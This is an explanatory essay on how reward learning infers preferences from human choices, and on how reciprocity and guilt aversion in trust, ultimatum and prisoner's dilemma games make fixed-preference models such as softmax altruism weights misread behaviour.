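# Learning rewards from human behaviour that reflects reciprocity

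## What does reward learning assume about the people it observes?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what people want by observing what they do. The system doing the inferring, called the learner, might watch someone drive or ask someone which of two answers is better. It then looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives each state, action or outcome a number for how much the person values it. Engineers use reward learning because they often cannot write such a rule themselves. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example, because most people can show what good driving looks like but hardly anyone can state exactly how it trades one aim off against another.

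Reward learning usually assumes one person doing a task alone. Preferences are harder to infer when people deal with each other, because they repay favours, punish slights and dislike letting each other down. The same sum of money can therefore be worth taking in one situation and not in another. The rewards a system infers from such choices depend on what its designers assumed about how preferences lead to actions.

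### From reward to behaviour and back

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for a Markov decision process, a standard description of a step-by-step task that consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a discount rate that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from the reward function and looks for a good policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each state.

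To infer a person's reward function from their behaviour, the learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the reward function produces that behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three common models. The simplest assumes that people always take the best action, so a single mistake would rule out the true reward function. The second, softmax choice or Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better options more often but not always. The third, maximal causal entropy, is related to softmax choice and assumes that people balance reward against keeping their behaviour varied.

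Softmax choice is the one that matters most here. If a person picks an option c from a set of options C, and r is her reward function, then

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

β measures how consistently she chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she approaches always choosing the best option. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue for the formula because it is the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for a person who on average gets within some fixed distance of the best available reward.

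For example, suppose a learner assigns equal probability to a woman valuing coffee one unit more than tea and to her valuing tea one unit more than coffee. With β = 1, she would choose coffee 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second. If she chooses coffee, the learner uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the first case to 73%. Two more choices of coffee would raise it to 95%. With β = 3, a single choice of coffee would raise it from 50% to 95%.

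So β determines how much the learner infers from each act. If the woman's true β is 1 and she prefers tea, she will still pick coffee about a quarter of the time. After one such choice, a learner that assumes β is 3 will be 95% sure that she prefers coffee. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from theory and experiments, that overestimating β is particularly damaging to the inferred reward.

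The formula covers much more than demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues apply it to a person who switches a robot off. Because she could have done nothing, the learner can treat her act as a preference for the robot standing still over whatever it was about to do. The learner needs only the set of options the person had and a way to translate each option into something the robot could do. If the learner has the wrong set of options, its inference is no longer valid, which matters for the game below.

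### Comparisons rest on the same formula

Most reward learning for today's language models uses comparisons. An annotator sees two responses and marks the better one. With only two options in the set, and both halves of the fraction divided by the numerator, the softmax formula becomes

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(1) − r(2)))).

Setting β to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model (1952). This choice only fixes the units of reward. In the model, the chance of preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

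Their experiment applied the method to deep reinforcement learning. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the clip they preferred. A neural network assigned a reward to every moment, the team summed these over each clip, and training adjusted the network until the sums predicted the contractors' picks. Meanwhile, a second network learned to act in ways that earned the predicted reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Designers are free to change the formula that links rewards to picks, and the team did so by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people keep making some errors however obvious the right answer is.

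*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard recipe for language models in the same terms. Developers first train the model to imitate responses that people have written. They then collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them with Bradley-Terry, and train the language model to score well on the reward model without straying too far from where it started. Demonstrations can also be used to learn a reward, and *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) derives an explicit one from the written responses.

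*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model. Preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. A single number captures them, and only the difference between two such numbers affects the choice. Judgments are also independent of one another and unaffected by who is judging. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. Economists know the model as the binary logit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that fitting one such score to many people's comparisons amounts to a rule for weighing people against each other, which nobody may have chosen on purpose, rather than uncovering a neutral "human preference".

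None of the four assumptions involves a second person whose behaviour the chooser might be responding to. In a Markov decision process, other people are part of the environment, like the weather and traffic.

### Several rewards, one behaviour

Even a learner with the right behavioural model and unlimited data usually cannot identify a single reward function. The extreme case is a reward function that gives zero to everything, which makes every policy optimal, but less trivial alternatives cause more problems.

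A man can stay at home or walk into a park. From the park, he can go on to a café or turn back. Here are two reward functions for him.

| Step | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walk into the park | 0 | 4 |
| Go on to the café | 5 | 1 |
| Turn back from the park | 0 | −4 |

The first describes a man who wants coffee, and the second describes one who loves entering parks, hates turning back and is indifferent to coffee. Yet under both, the walk to the café totals 5 and the other two courses of action total 0. The gap between his options is also the same under both at every choice, so he behaves the same way, with or without softmax noise.

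Potential shaping turns the first function into the second. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero for states where the task ends. It then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where γ is the discount rate. In the example, Φ is 4 for the park and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 1 for simplicity, so the man gains 4 on entering the park and loses 4 on leaving it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential shaping never changes which policy is best. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless one knows more about the environment.

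*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which reward functions each kind of data fails to tell apart. Two kinds of change to the reward function leave a softmax chooser's complete policy the same. One is potential shaping, and the other is moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average fixed. Suppose a commuter prefers walking to the bus stop, where she catches the bus half the time, to a taxi worth 3 to her. Catching the bus might be worth 10 and missing it 0, or the reverse, because the average is 5 either way. If the service improves and she catches the bus nine times in ten, the walk is worth 9 under the first reward function but only 1 under the second, so a learner using the second would send her to the taxi.

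In general, the ambiguity of softmax demonstrations does not harm the choice of policy as long as the learner uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it. Skalse and colleagues show that if the environment changes, there may be no guarantee about the policy the learner chooses.

Asking people to compare options can narrow down the possible reward functions. It would help to ask the man in the park to rank single steps, because the first reward function puts going on to the café above entering the park and the second puts it below. Ranking whole outings from his front door would not help, because the two functions agree on those totals. Noisy answers are more informative here than perfect ones. Someone who picks the better option 73% of the time reveals a gap of one unit, and someone who picks it 95% of the time reveals a gap of three, but a person who never errs reveals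 only the order. This works only if the noise has the softmax form, and Skalse and colleagues stress how heavily their results depend on that. The learner infers the size of a preference from the rate of mistakes, so anything else that makes a person choose differently on different occasions also affects the inferred size.

### Copying people and learning what they value

How much these assumptions matter depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation learning, where the aim is to reproduce a person's behaviour, from learning what the person wants, perhaps so that a machine can act for her. In imitation learning, the inferred reward can be wrong as long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour. It has to be right if the aim is to learn what she wants.

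In an essay on IRL with a faulty model, Steinhardt and Evans show that a learner can predict behaviour well while getting the reward wrong. In their example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that models her as enjoying boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time, so it will look successful if judged by its predictions. But if a shortcut to the goal opens up, the learner will wrongly predict that she continues the boring task.

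Another experiment concerned procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious job and does it on the last possible day. After six days of delay, a learner that assumed softmax choice inferred with high confidence that the job mattered less to her than the effort it would take. When she finished the job after all, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned roughly to its initial estimate. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the common habit of giving the present too much weight, never inferred with confidence that she did not care.

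*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* finds that a softmax model with β estimated from the data can approximate many known biases well enough to improve the inferred reward. But as Alice's case shows, the model can also treat a pattern that has a cause as random noise, and the learner then has no record that there was anything to explain.

More data does not always help. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of real and hypothetical circumstances, but most people who know something about addiction would still hesitate to offer him cigarettes on that basis. Christiano draws the general conclusion that a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a system to mimic her perfectly. To do better than she does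 by her own standards, the system needs a behavioural model that identifies which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews methods that model people as uncertain or estimate how their choices fall short of the best one, and notes that these methods assume a person's policy stays fixed over time. Most methods of this kind address one person's errors in pursuing their own goals. When two people interact, their behaviour may contain no errors and still not fit the methods' assumptions.

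### A trust game in two versions

A small game illustrates the difficulty. Two strangers, A and B, play once and never meet again. A moves first and chooses either Out, which ends the game, or Trust, which lets B choose Share or Keep.

| Course of play | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 5 | 5 |
| Trust, then Share | 8 | 8 |
| Trust, then Keep | 0 | 12 |

The numbers are material payoffs, meaning the money each player receives, without counting feelings about the other player. If A cares only about money and is neutral about risk, Trust is worth choosing only when the chance that B will share is above five in eight. Sharing costs B 4 and brings A 8.

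In the control version, A has no choice. B picks between the last two rows, which give either 8 to each player or 0 to A and 12 to B.

Suppose B shares in the first version and keeps in the second. B had the same two options both times, with the same payoffs. Out was never among B's options, so it does not enter the softmax formula for B's choice. If B's reward function depends only on who ends up with what, the formula gives the same probability of Share in both versions, and the learner has to treat the difference as chance. If the difference persists over many rounds with many Bs, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

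The learner's designers could let the reward also depend on A's move, so that sharing after Trust gets one number and sharing unprompted gets another. This reward fits both choices but does not explain why the numbers differ, so it gives no guidance for a third situation, such as one where A trusted B by accident or will never find out what B did. B may have been returning a kindness or may have felt bound by what A expected, and these motives would lead B to choose differently in such situations.

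An imitator only has to share after Trust and keep otherwise. But a system that has to divide money on B's behalf needs to know whether B wants A to have the 8, and the two choices do not determine that.

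## How do reciprocity, guilt and expectations shape what people choose?

Economists have two well-developed explanations for why B shares the money after A trusts him but keeps it when A had no choice. One is intrinsic reciprocity, the desire to return kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness for its own sake. The other is guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than they expected. Under both, B's choice depends on what he thinks A expected of him. If he thinks she expected more, reciprocity makes him less inclined to share, because her trust looks less kind, while guilt aversion makes him more inclined to share, because he would feel worse about keeping the money.

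### Utilities that depend on beliefs

In ordinary game theory, a player's utility depends only on how the game ends, but in a psychological game it also depends on beliefs, such as what one player thinks another expects. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced psychological games in 1989, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg extended the framework in 2009 to let utility also depend on other players' beliefs and on beliefs that change during play (Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg, 2019, *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*).

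Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, give the example of a traveller who takes a taxi from a foreign airport. She has M in her wallet and tips t, while the driver expects τ. Her utility is

(M − t) − θ · max(τ − t, 0).

The first part is the money she has left, and the second is her guilt, which grows the further her tip falls short of what the driver expected. θ measures how much she minds that guilt. If θ is above 1, the guilt from holding back a unit of money outweighs the benefit of keeping it, so she tips exactly what she thinks the driver expects. Because her tip follows that expectation, she may tip generously in one country and not at all in the next without any change in her preferences.

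Choosing better numbers for the outcomes does not remove the need to model beliefs. *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (Rabin, 1993) shows this with a simple game. A man and a woman each choose between the opera and a boxing match. Both would rather be together than apart, but he prefers the opera and she prefers boxing. Suppose he believes she is going to the boxing. If he also thinks she expects him there, she has done nothing hostile, and he does best to join her. If he thinks she expects him at the opera, he concludes that she is making her own evening worse to spoil his. When the stakes are small enough, he then strictly prefers to go to the opera alone.

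His options, their outcomes and her action are the same in both cases, yet his preference between the two options reverses. No single assignment of numbers to the outcomes can explain this, because it would have to rank boxing above opera and opera above boxing. His preference also depends on his second-order belief, meaning what he thinks she expects.

### How to measure kindness

Rabin measures how kind a player is by comparing what he believes he is giving the other player with an equitable payoff, which is halfway between the most and the least he could have given, leaving aside options that waste money. Giving more than that is kind and giving less is unkind. Each player's utility is his material payoff plus a term that rewards him for being kind to someone he believes is kind and unkind to someone he believes is unkind.

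Rabin uses the prisoner's dilemma to show that fixed altruism can't explain why someone would cooperate only with a cooperator. In this game, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. In his version, both receive 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, he receives 6 and the other nothing. If a player gives the other's payoff a fixed altruism weight w, he cooperates with a cooperator when w is above 1/2, because doing so lowers his own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 4. He cooperates with a defector when w is above 1/5, because doing so lowers his payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 5. Anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator would therefore cooperate with a defector too.

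Rabin cites a review of one-shot public goods experiments in which participants typically contributed 40% to 60% of the amount that would have been best for the group, although they would have earned the most by contributing little or nothing. They became much less willing to contribute when they thought others were not doing their share. If the utility function includes reciprocity and the stakes are small enough, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, which is consistent with this evidence.

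Kindness also depends on having a choice. Rabin considers a version of the game in which the second player has to cooperate. The first player then defects because, in Rabin's words, "you are not grateful to somebody who is simply doing what he must". He concedes that the psychological evidence supports only a milder version of this, and says the result is so stark because he left pure altruism out of the model.

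### Reciprocity when one player moves first

Rabin's model assumes that players choose at the same time, so it works poorly when one sees the other's move first. In a prisoner's dilemma played in sequence, for example, it allows an equilibrium in which the second player plans to cooperate whatever the first does. Because the first player never defects in that equilibrium, the model does not require the second player's planned response to defection to make sense.

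Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, fix this by having players revise their beliefs after every move. They also assume that players treat each other's moves as deliberate and make the choice that is best for them at every point, even points they did not expect to reach. A player who sees the other defect can no longer regard him as kind, so she defects too. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger note that in experiments almost nobody cooperates after a defection.

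Their model applies directly to the trust game between A and B. Let q be the probability of Share that B thinks A expects. As B sees it, A believed that trusting him would bring him 8 with probability q and 12 otherwise, which averages 12 − 4q, and that Out would bring him 5. The equitable payoff is the average of the two, (17 − 4q)/2. A's kindness in trusting is the difference between what she believed she was giving and this average:

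(12 − 4q) − (17 − 4q)/2 = (7 − 4q)/2.

B's own kindness is easier to work out because nothing happens after his move. He can give A 8 or 0, and the average is 4, so Share has a kindness of 4 and Keep a kindness of −4. His utility is his money plus Y times his own kindness times A's kindness as he sees it, where Y is the strength of his reciprocity:

Share: 8 + 2Y(7 − 4q)

Keep: 12 − 2Y(7 − 4q)

So B shares if Y(7 − 4q) > 1.

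Trusting B is kind whatever A expects, because (7 − 4q)/2 is never below 1.5, but it is kinder the less she expects back. If A is sure that B will keep the money, she expects him to end up with 12, and he shares if Y is above 1/7. If she is sure that he will share, she expects him to end up with only 8, and he shares if Y is above 1/3. Her kindness falls as q rises only because she expects B to end up with less. Her own gain from trusting plays no part in the calculation.

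In the control version, A has no alternative, so the most and the least she could have given B are the same and her kindness is zero. The reciprocity term in B's utility is then zero too, so he just compares 12 with 8 and keeps the money, however large Y is.

In equilibrium, A's expectation has to be correct. If Y is above 1/3, B shares and A expects it. If Y is below 1/7, he keeps and she expects that. Between these values, A cannot be certain of either choice and be correct. If she is certain he will share, her action is not kind enough for him to give up 4, so he keeps. If she is certain he will keep, her action is so kind that he shares. The only consistent value of q is (7 − 1/Y)/4, which is 3/4 when Y is 1/4. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger find a similar middle range in the prisoner's dilemma. They interpret such probabilities as the proportion of people in a population who choose each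 action, not as individuals choosing at random. In a population where every B has a Y of 1/4, three in four would share and the rest would keep, although they all have the same preferences.

### Choices inside the kindness formula

Some details of the formula are conventions. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger see no deep reason to use the average of the most and the least rather than another point in between. They chose it because it is simple and, they say, does not affect the general pattern of results.

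Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger are more careful about which options count. Suppose A could also blow up the experiment and leave both players with −100. The average of the most and the least she could give B would then fall so far that even Out would look generous. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger therefore ignore that option when calculating the least A could give. They exclude any strategy if another one never leaves anyone worse off and sometimes leaves someone better off.

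The units matter more for estimating Y. Rabin measures kindness as a fraction of what was possible, so it does not grow with the sums involved, and money matters more relative to kindness as the stakes rise. He finds this realistic. He expects most people to reject an offer of 10 cents when splitting a dollar, but the vast majority to accept $1 million out of $10 million. He cites one experiment that partly confirms the idea.

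Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger measure kindness in money and multiply one player's kindness by the other's, so the reciprocity term grows with the square of the stakes. If every payoff in the trust game were ten times larger, B would share if 10Y(7 − 4q) > 1. A person with a Y of 0.05 would always keep the money in the original game and always share in the larger one. Rabin expects higher stakes to have the opposite effect, so a value of Y estimated from small sums may be badly wrong for large ones.

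### Guilt and letting people down

Guilt aversion can affect a player's choices even when nobody has been kind. *Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2007) defines letting another player down as leaving her with less money than she expected before play started. In its model of simple guilt, a player's utility is his material payoff minus θ, his sensitivity to guilt, times the shortfall he causes.

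An A who trusts B expects to receive 8q. If he shares, she gets 8, which is at least what she expected. If he keeps the money, she gets nothing and falls short by the full 8q. B's utilities are therefore

Share: 8

Keep: 12 − 8θq

and he shares if θq > 1/2.

The same condition holds in the control version, where q is what B thinks A expects of someone whose decision she could not influence. B keeps the money if he thinks she expects little, but he may share it if he thinks she expects a great deal, even though she has done nothing for him.

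Guilt can make expectations self-fulfilling. Suppose θ is above 1/2. If B knows that A expects him to share, he shares. If he knows that she expects him to keep the money, he feels no guilt about keeping it, so he keeps it. Two towns whose people all have the same θ could therefore settle into opposite habits.

B can infer something about A's expectations from her decision. If he thinks she cares only about money, he can infer from her trust that q is at least 5/8, the point at which trusting starts to pay, and he will share if θ is above 4/5. In their survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg work through this reasoning, called psychological forward induction, in a similar game.

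They also discuss promises, following an argument by Charness and Dufwenberg (2006). Suppose B promises to share before A decides. If she believes him, and he knows that she does, q rises to nearly 1, and a θ only slightly above 1/2 is enough to make him keep his word. Under reciprocity, the same promise makes sharing less likely, because A is being less kind if she is confident of getting 8 back. Under guilt aversion, talking helps only if it raises expectations.

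Guilt aversion differs from generosity, and the two can lead to different choices. In an example from *Guilt in Games*, Ann chooses between two options for Bob. One pays him $5 for certain, and the other pays him $12 or nothing with equal chances. If Bob expects her to gamble, he expects $6 on average. The gamble leaves him $6 short half the time, or $3 on average, while the safe option leaves him only $1 short. A guilt-averse Ann with no money of her own at stake therefore picks the safe option, although it gives Bob less on average. Someone who only wanted Bob to have as much money as possible would gamble.

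Battigalli and Dufwenberg also model a second kind of guilt, in which people mind being blamed. Cleo has $2, which Ann and Bob can each try to steal. A lone thief gets all of it, and two thieves get $1 each. With simple guilt, there is an equilibrium in which neither steals if θ is above 1, because a thief's guilt over taking the $2 Cleo expected to keep would outweigh the gain. With guilt from blame, it also matters that Cleo would not know who took her money. She cannot be more than 50% sure of both suspects, so at least one of them would carry no more than half the blame. If θ is between 1 and 2, that person would steal.

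Both versions count expectations even when they are unreasonable. If the taxi driver expected to get the traveller's entire wallet, she would feel guilty under the formula for keeping any of it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledge in their survey that this may be unrealistic, and that she might instead find him obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing.

### What happens when expectations rise

The two conditions for sharing in the trust game respond to q in opposite ways.

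| Probability of Share that B thinks A expects (q) | A reciprocal B shares if Y is above | A guilt-averse B shares if θ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | No value is high enough |
| 1/4 | 0.17 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Suppose one B is purely reciprocal, with a Y of 0.22, and another is purely guilt-averse, with a θ of 0.8. If both think that A puts the chance of sharing at one half, the reciprocal B shares and the guilt-averse B keeps the money. If both think that she puts it at three quarters, the reciprocal B keeps the money and the guilt-averse B shares.

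Most people probably have some of each motive. Adding both terms to B's utility gives the condition

Y(7 − 4q) + 2θq > 1.

If θ is exactly twice Y, the two effects of q cancel and the condition becomes 7Y > 1. A person with a Y of 0.2 and a θ of 0.4 would therefore share regardless of what he thought A expected. An observer who saw that his choices did not respond to expectations might conclude that he had neither motive, even though he would not share without them.

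The motives also lead to different choices in new situations. Suppose A meant to choose Out but pressed the wrong button, and B knows it. A reciprocal B keeps the money, because A was trying to give him less and he has no kindness to return. But A expected to receive 5, so keeping the money would let her down by 5. A guilt-averse B shares if 5θ is above 4, or θ is above 0.8.

If payments sometimes get lost, an A who receives nothing cannot tell whether B kept the money. A reciprocal B has no reason to see A's trust as less deliberate, and a B with simple guilt still dislikes causing her loss. But a B who minds only being blamed has less reason to share, because A may blame bad luck for her loss.

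### Do people respond to intentions?

Someone who returns a favour may not care about kindness or guilt. Strategic reciprocity means returning kindness or unkindness for the sake of a later benefit. A selfish B might share with an A he expects to meet again, so that she keeps trusting him. Fear of retaliation can also lead a selfish person to act fairly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or rejects the split, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Rabin points out that a player may propose a fair split out of a sense of fairness or just from worry that the other player will reject anything less.

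Experimenters can rule out most strategic motives by letting strangers play once and anonymously, but a player who gives money back may still be acting out of generosity rather than reciprocity. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, makes this criticism of an experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe. Strangers were paired, and each person received $10. The first mover could send any part of her $10 to the second, the experimenters tripled that amount, and the second mover could return any amount he liked. First movers sent $5.16 on average and second movers returned $4.66. When the experimenters repeated the game with people who had seen these results, the averages were $5.36 and $6.46.

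Other economists had counted such results as proof of reciprocity. Cox objects that the second movers might have returned the money out of altruism or a dislike of inequality, whatever the first movers had done. He designed three treatments to separate these motives:

- In the first, 32 pairs played the original game.
- In the second, with 30 pairs, second movers could not return anything, so first movers had no reason to send money in the hope of getting some back.
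- In the third, with 32 pairs, first movers made no decision. Both players started with the amounts that the first movers' decisions had produced in the original game, and second movers then chose how much to give.

Second movers have the same money and the same options in the first and third treatments, so the difference in what they return measures reciprocity. The difference between what first movers send in the first and second treatments measures trust.

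To keep decisions anonymous, Cox had participants draw sealed envelopes containing lettered keys, which they later used to collect their money from locked mailboxes. Not even the experimenters could link a decision to a person. He also did not tell participants in the third treatment that other people's decisions had determined their starting amounts, because one person's kindness might have made them more generous to someone else. *Pay It Forward* (Chuan and Zhang, 2025) offers some support for this precaution. In that experiment, people could give to strangers, in some cases after receiving a gift from an unrelated benefactor, and the results suggest that people do pass kindness on.

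*Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable* reports results from a simpler comparison, close to the two versions of the game between A and B. In a trust game, 21 of 33 second movers (64%) cooperated after the first mover had trusted them. In a matching game where the first mover had no decision to make, 8 of 24 (33%) cooperated. McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003), in *Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games*, had used a similar design to compare theories in which only outcomes matter with theories in which intentions matter too. In one version the first mover chose freely, and in the other the rules required the first mover to trust. *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable* says they found essentially the same pattern.

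The 30-percentage-point gap is hard to explain if people care only about who ends up with what. But the samples are small, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 55 points. The results also count against pure reciprocity, since a third of the second movers cooperated with someone who had done nothing for them. If a third of second movers in the trust game would have cooperated anyway, the first mover's choice explains only about half of the cooperation in that game.

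Intentions should matter for unkindness as well. Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game offers 1 out of 10 and expects the responder to accept. If her only alternative was an even split, the responder's equitable payoff is 3 and the offer has a kindness of −2. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, the responder then rejects it if Y is above 1/18. If her only alternative was to offer nothing, the equitable payoff is 0.5, so the same offer is slightly kind and the responder accepts. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) ran an experiment of this kind, in which responders faced identical offers from proposers with different alternatives.

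Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger describe the evidence available to them as somewhat mixed. They cite one experiment, by Bolton and colleagues (1996), in which only the final distribution of money mattered, but they also list five studies that suggest people care about both distribution and reciprocity, especially when punishing unkindness. In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) respond to such evidence with a model in which a person's kindness depends on both the outcome and the intention behind it.

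In *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007) tested Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model more directly. They ran a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game, and used participants' reported beliefs to work out what the theory predicted for each person. Second movers behaved in line with the theory in both games. About 80% of first movers made a choice that was best for them either in money or once reciprocity was included, and nearly all the rest were kinder than the theory allows. The 80% figure is limited support for the theory because it includes people who may have cared only about money.

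Comparing voluntary with involuntary trust does not separate reciprocity from guilt. When A chooses to trust B, she is kind to him, but she also gives him reason to think she expects him to share. When the rules make the choice for her, he learns nothing about her expectations. A guilt-averse B with a θ of 0.9 would share if he put q at 5/8 after a voluntary choice and keep the money if he put it at 1/2 after a forced one. His choices would match those of someone repaying a kindness, so we would need evidence of what he thought A expected to tell the two apart.

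## What goes wrong when a reciprocal choice is read as a fixed preference?

The simplest way to allow for B's generosity is to give him a fixed altruism weight w, so that his utility is his own money plus w times A's. After Trust, sharing is worth 8 + 8w to him and keeping is worth 12, so he shares if w is above 0.5. The payoffs are the same in the control version, where A has no choice, so B keeps the money there only if w is below 0.5. If B shares in the first version and keeps in the second, no value of w fits both choices.

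A learner that assumes softmax choice would not detect a contradiction, because softmax choice allows for mistakes. It would fit a value of w that gives wrong predictions.

### One weight for two sharing rates

Suppose B plays both versions many times, always with new strangers, and shares 80% of the time after Trust and 20% of the time in the control. These rates are hypothetical, and the calculations based on them are worked examples rather than published results. With β = 1, the softmax formula gives

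P(Share) = 1 / (1 + exp(4 − 8w)),

and the learner picks the w that best matches the choices it has seen.

| What the learner sees | Inferred w | Predicted sharing after Trust | Predicted sharing in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game only | 0.67 | 80% | 80% |
| Control only | 0.33 | 20% | 20% |
| Equal amounts of both | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

A learner that sees only the trust game predicts B's behaviour there perfectly, so testing it on more rounds of the same game would not reveal its mistake. It treats what B feels towards someone who has just trusted him as a taste for giving money to people in general. If a system used w = 0.67 to manage B's money, it would spend $6 to get $10 to a stranger who had done nothing for him. Going by his choices in the control, B would want to spend no more than about $3.30.

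Pooling the data does not help. The learner now has the average right, but it is off by 30 percentage points in each version.

When the choices come from many people and chance decides who plays which version, fixed differences in generosity between people, however large, cannot explain a lasting gap in sharing rates between the two versions. Both groups should contain about the same proportion of people with a w above 0.5, so they should share at about the same rate.

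Altruism weights fitted to reciprocal choices can look strange. In the experiment in *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable*, 64% of second movers cooperated after being trusted, and 33% did so when the first mover had no decision to make. Cooperating left the first mover with $15 and the second with $25, while defecting left the first with nothing and the second with $40. Second movers who cooperated gave up $15 to bring the other person $15, which makes sense under a fixed altruism weight w only if w is at least 1. The paper does not fit such a weight, but with β = 1 per dollar, the 64% implies a w of 1.04 and the 33% a w of 0.95. Taken literally, these weights mean that students in both groups cared about as much for a stranger's dollar as for their own.

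The two weights are close together because, with $15 at stake, a small change in w has a large effect on the probability of cooperating. If β were 0.1, the same data would give weights of 1.37 and 0.54. The value of β, which the learner may have assumed, therefore strongly affects how much more the second movers seem to care about someone who has trusted them.

In the original comparison, the version without a first move also lacked the option of $10 each, which could have affected second movers' choices because people may judge an outcome against the available alternatives. To test this, the experimenters ran the full trust game again but let a coin toss decide the first move. They sent the first movers out of the room before the toss and told the second movers which branch went with heads and which with tails. Only 7 of 20 second movers cooperated, about the same proportion as in the version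 without a first move. So it seems to matter that a person chose to trust them, and not just that the other outcome was possible.

### The same person can look spiteful

Now suppose B is the responder in an ultimatum game and rejects an offer of 2 out of 10. Accepting would have been worth 2 + 8w to him and rejecting is worth 0, so w must be below −0.25. He now seems willing to give up money to reduce a stranger's, though earlier he seemed to value a stranger's money at more than half his own.

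Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, found the same conflict in real data. Contributions in public goods experiments imply that people put a positive weight on other people's money, but rejections in ultimatum games imply a negative weight. Levine began with the natural explanation that the population contains both altruistic and spiteful people, in the same proportions in every game.

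That explanation failed even within the ultimatum game. Levine used data from an experiment in four countries and looked only at the last of ten rounds, when players had had time to learn. He could calculate from the rejections how many responders were spiteful and how spiteful they had to be. Because the proposers came from the same population, the theory also predicted how much they would demand for themselves, and they demanded substantially less than it predicted.

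Reciprocity explains B's three choices without any change in his preferences. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula, B's kindness rises by one unit for every unit A receives, so the reciprocity term acts like an altruism weight equal to Y, the strength of his reciprocity, times the kindness he sees in the other player. The table shows this weight when Y is 0.22 and B thinks A put the chance of sharing at one half. It also assumes that the proposer in the ultimatum game could have offered an even split, so the offer of 2 has a kindness of −1.5.

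| Situation | B's choice | Fixed w needed | Y times the other's kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chose Trust | Share | Above 0.5 | 0.55 |
| A had no choice | Keep | Below 0.5 | 0 |
| Proposer offered 2 out of 10 | Reject | Below −0.25 | −0.33 |

Any Y above 0.2 produces all three choices. This shows only that a single unchanging motive can look like generosity, indifference and spite.

Getting the sign of w wrong can do more harm than getting its size wrong. If a learner had seen only the ultimatum game and then managed B's money using a w of −0.33, it would spend $1 of his money to make a stranger lose $4. B would never choose this unless the stranger had treated him badly.

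### Reciprocity can pass for noise

Suppose the learner sees B share once after Trust and reject once in the ultimatum game. With β = 1, the best single weight is 0.125, halfway between the two thresholds of 0.5 and −0.25. At that weight, each of B's choices has a probability below 5%, so the learner infers that B is mildly generous and made a mistake both times.

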